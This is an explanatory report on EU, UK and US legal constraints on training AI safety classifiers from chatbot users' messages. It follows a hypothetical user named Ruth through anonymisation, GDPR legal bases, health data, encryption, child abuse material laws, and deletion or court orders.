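The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, issued its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the guidelines, identifying people means distinguishing them from others so that someone could treat them differently, with or without a name. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, given the methods someone is reasonably likely to use. Possible attackers include partners, colleagues, rogue employees and criminals, and the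 board warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, then sent some to the consultancy Deloitte without the writers' names. The court held that such data is not always personal for a recipient who can't identify the writers. But the agency still had to tell the writers that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty depends on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

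Suppose Ruth's provider gives its features to a university. If the university works independently and has no realistic way to identify anyone, the features may be anonymous for the university. They remain personal data for the provider, which must tell Ruth who may receive them. They also remain personal data for a contractor that trains the classifier on the provider's instructions, because under the draft guidelines a contractor's position depends on whom its client can identify.

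The guidelines treat data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific and meaningful about them. Data that fails one of these tests needs closer analysis but may still be anonymous. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protections but can't replace them.

A label stored under Ruth's account code is personal data. A label stored with only a random number and the week may not be, if hundreds of other records look the same. But Ruth's label is stored in the same row as her embedding, so anyone who links the embedding to her also learns the label. Totals can also be personal data. In the guidelines' example, a company's six engineers earn €550,000 in total and five of them together earn €480,000, which reveals that the sixth earns €70,000.

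Applying the tests to an embedding takes some interpretation, but a provider should assume that an embedding of a private message is personal data. The combination of its 768 numbers is almost always unique, and earlier experiments recovered many short texts from embeddings. Encrypting the embedding limits who can read it, but the EDPB notes that encryption is reversible by design. Adding noise may help only for a time, because new methods such as the denoising attack published in August can weaken that protection. The EDPB advises organisations to reassess anonymous data periodically.

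For classifiers, the main guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators can consider whether the developer prevented overfitting, used differential privacy (DP) and tested known attacks. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. If the developer's documents don't show that its measures worked, regulators can find a breach for that reason alone.

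The draft guidelines suggest comparing a result produced with a person's record to one produced without it. If an attacker could reach the same conclusion about Ruth from both, the conclusion didn't come from her data. Differential privacy limits how much the two results can differ, so a small epsilon is good evidence that a classifier is anonymous, but the opinion doesn't set a value for epsilon.

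By this reasoning, if Ruth's employer used the classifier to infer from her work emails that she is at risk, this would not show that the classifier contains her data. Detecting that a counselling charity had trained it on her messages would be different, because that reveals something about her that came from her own records. The guidelines give the similar example of inferring that someone belongs to a rowing club.

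An attack also has to be reliable enough to act on. The guidelines don't count an attack as successful if someone correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of the inferred salaries is right. The attack by Hughes and colleagues would probably not count either when only 4% of its positive results are correct. An attack by Ruth's former partner would be harder to dismiss if he had 100 of her messages and could become about 70% confident.

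### The EU may change the rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a draft from the member states removed the new definition in February 2026. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the agreed text keeps the existing definition and adds Article 25a, on when data without names is still personal. The law firm reads Article 25a as following the court's ruling.

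Critics expect a larger change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the Austrian privacy group noyb warns that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR. A provider might then argue that features filed under a code are no longer personal data. If the article does follow the ruling, that argument would be weak for a provider that can still connect the code to Ruth.

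None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations begin only after the European Parliament agrees on its own position, and Parliament was still discussing the package in November.

### Using service data to train a classifier

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. A provider training a safety classifier might instead rely on "legitimate interest", which has three tests. The provider's interest must be lawful, specific and real, the provider must need the data to pursue it, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. The opinion gives detecting fraud and improving threat detection as examples of interests that could qualify.

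Under the second test, the EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if a model that doesn't use any would achieve the purpose. OpenAI's early self-harm classifier improved far more with real records than with synthetic ones, which would support a provider's case for using real records. Using them would be harder to justify for a spam filter that works nearly as well with generated examples. The provider should compare real and synthetic data on its own task, with current methods.

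The third test depends partly on what users expect. Someone who confides in a chatbot might expect it to show a helpline, but not expect the provider to use the message to adjust a classifier that is applied to other people. Mentioning this use in a privacy policy doesn't by itself show that users expect it. The provider can strengthen its case by removing identifiers, offering an unconditional opt-out, and waiting between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to object.

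The GDPR also restricts the use of data for a new purpose. For some legal bases, the provider has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, how sensitive the data is and what the consequences might be. Scanning Ruth's message to decide whether she needs help is closely related to providing the chatbot, but training on it is less so.

When a business customer such as a bank uses a chatbot provider to process its employees' messages, the provider normally acts on the customer's instructions. If the provider trained a classifier on those messages for its own use, it would become responsible for that new purpose and would need its own legal basis, as well as permission under the contract.

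### Why distress detection needs more than a legitimate interest

The GDPR prohibits using health data unless one of a short list of exemptions applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. Ruth's statement that she is hurting herself is information about her health, and so is the label "self-harm", even though a program produced it.

Explicit consent is the simplest exemption. Another allows the use of health data to protect someone's life when that person can't consent, but training a classifier months later doesn't protect Ruth's life. Exemptions for research and important public interests generally depend on further conditions in EU or national law, so a company can't invoke them just by calling its classifier beneficial.

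A provider can't avoid the rule by collecting everything and sorting it afterwards. The opinion cites a ruling that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. A random sample of chatbot conversations will almost certainly contain a sensitive item.

The EDPB says that anonymising records is itself a use of personal data, so it needs a legal basis, plus an exemption if the data concerns health. The provider may rely on the basis and exemption it already had if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. Otherwise, a program that decrypts Ruth's message inside a TEE, computes an embedding and deletes the message needs its own exemption.

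Consent is therefore the safest legal basis for training distress classifiers in Europe. The provider should ask for it separately and show the helpline whether or not the user agrees.

The Digital Omnibus could relax these rules. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the member states support a new exemption for sensitive data in AI development, with added safeguards. Accounts conflict on another proposed article, 88bis, which concerns legitimate interest. The Paypers reports noyb's view that AI companies would be presumed to have an overriding interest. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* says that building or running an AI system would not be a legitimate interest by itself, so a company would still have to justify its use of the data. Until a final text passes, a provider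 should plan under the existing rules.

### Encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the intended recipients read a message, because the company that carries it has no key. If Ruth sent her message to her sister on WhatsApp or Signal, the company couldn't read it. Her message to the chatbot isn't protected from the provider in this way, because the provider's system is the recipient.

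*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a shared AI model on such messages is incompatible with encryption. The argument rests on the technical definition of encryption, which requires that an outsider who knows a message's length can learn nothing else about its content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. A self-harm label reveals far more than a first letter. People outside the conversation can also use a shared classifier's weights, which are derived from the messages.

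They also argue that encryption protects people partly because it is ordinary. A journalist or dissident who uses it doesn't stand out when billions of people use it to chat with their families.

They do allow some AI features. The phone should process messages itself where possible. If processing happens elsewhere, no third party may see or use the content, and the system may use it only to fulfil that user's requests. AI assistants should generally be off until users turn them on. Running the training program in a TEE wouldn't satisfy these conditions, because the resulting classifier would serve other people.

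The best reply is that encryption does not stop people in a conversation from sharing it. Ruth can show her sister's message to a friend or report an abusive one to the platform. If her phone computed the features, showed her exactly what it would send and sent nothing without her agreement, the company would learn only what she chose to disclose.

Local processing fully protects Ruth's message if nothing leaves her phone. A classifier on the phone could show her a helpline without revealing the message to anyone. But to improve a classifier for everybody, the phone has to send something. The company could combine contributions from many phones under differential privacy, but even with a small epsilon, the result could change an observer's odds of guessing correctly about her message. The strict definition of encryption allows essentially no change in those odds, so the system would break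 the promise even though it would leak very little.

Consent has a different weakness, because one person can't consent for everyone in a conversation. Ruth can agree to share her own words, but her sister's replies may describe a divorce or an illness. If each person in a group of eight independently had a 30% chance of agreeing, all eight would agree in fewer than one in 10,000 such groups.

Consent is most convincing when someone deliberately sends a particular message to the company, for example to report abuse. The company then becomes a recipient and should make that clear. Consent is least convincing when it is a setting that covers whole conversations. Knodel and colleagues make a strong case against such settings and against any use by default. They note that companies have been quietly changing their terms to allow AI training on more user data, and that the FTC has raised concerns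 about this.

### Child sexual abuse material

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in both the United States and the UK, and consent can't make using it lawful. A company therefore can't build a collection of it to train a classifier, however securely it stores the images.

US companies must report apparent abuse material they find. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review and reporting even when a customer has zero data retention. The promise that staff can't read customers' content doesn't apply to these images.

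A 2024 US law, the REPORT Act, requires companies to preserve for a year what they report. They may keep it longer to help prevent the sexual exploitation of children online. A lawyer might argue that this purpose includes improving a classifier, but the law does not expressly permit training, and a company that wrongly relied on that argument could face criminal charges.

In the UK, copying an illegal image can count as making one, but the law provides a defence when the copying is necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. In November 2025, the UK government proposed allowing approved AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate such images. This permission would not by itself allow a company to train a classifier on real abuse images.

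Storing derived features, such as hashes or embeddings, instead of images may not avoid these laws. Both countries' definitions of illegal images include stored data that someone can convert into an image. A 256-bit hash holds too little detail for a faithful copy, but attacks on some image embeddings have produced recognisable pictures of people. It is uncertain how a court would treat an embedding that yields only a rough reconstruction, so a company should get legal advice before storing any.

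Most developers can rely on specialists instead. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says the company removes abuse material from its training data and detects uploads with a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. A developer that needs to train its own classifier could send code to the police, as researchers did with the Data Airlock.

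### Court orders and deletion requests

A court can demand any data that a provider holds and can decrypt. A deletion request covers only the data of the person who makes it, so the provider has to find that data first. The table shows how a court demand and a deletion request would each affect Ruth's records.

| What the provider keeps | Court order to disclose | Ruth's request to delete |
|---|---|---|
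| Raw record | Reaches the message until the provider deletes it or destroys its key | The provider finds it through her account and deletes it |
| Features with an account code | Reaches her label and embedding, even after the message is gone | The provider finds them through her account and deletes them |
| Features with a random number | Reaches the whole store, but her account doesn't lead to her row | Ruth may have to supply the message so the provider can find the row |
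| Trained classifier | Reaches the weights, which hold no readable copy of the message | Depends on whether anyone could still obtain her data from it |

A court can also order a provider to stop deleting records, as one did to OpenAI in its case with *The New York Times*. A short retention period therefore protects only the records that the provider deletes before such an order. The GDPR's right to deletion has exceptions, including for data that a company needs for legal claims.

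The random record number makes both routes harder but still possible. The GDPR doesn't require a provider to keep Ruth's account code just to answer her requests, but it lets her supply information that would identify her data. If she sends the exact message again, the provider can compute its embedding, find the matching row and delete it. An opponent in a lawsuit who had the message could ask a court to order the same search.

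Deleting a record from the training data doesn't change a classifier that has already learned from it. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR doesn't apply to the operation of an anonymous classifier, even if the developer trained it unlawfully, though regulators can still act against the original training. If someone could still obtain personal data from the classifier, regulators can also order the developer to erase part of the training data or, where that is impossible, all of the data or the classifier itself. They must consider whether the order is proportionate, and may take into account that retraining could fix the problem.

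US regulators have also required companies to delete models. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

A provider can retrain the classifier without Ruth's record only if it still has everyone else's. Deleting all its features after a year reduces what a court or an intruder can obtain, but if a regulator later objected to the use of her record, the provider might have to collect a new training set or withdraw the classifier.
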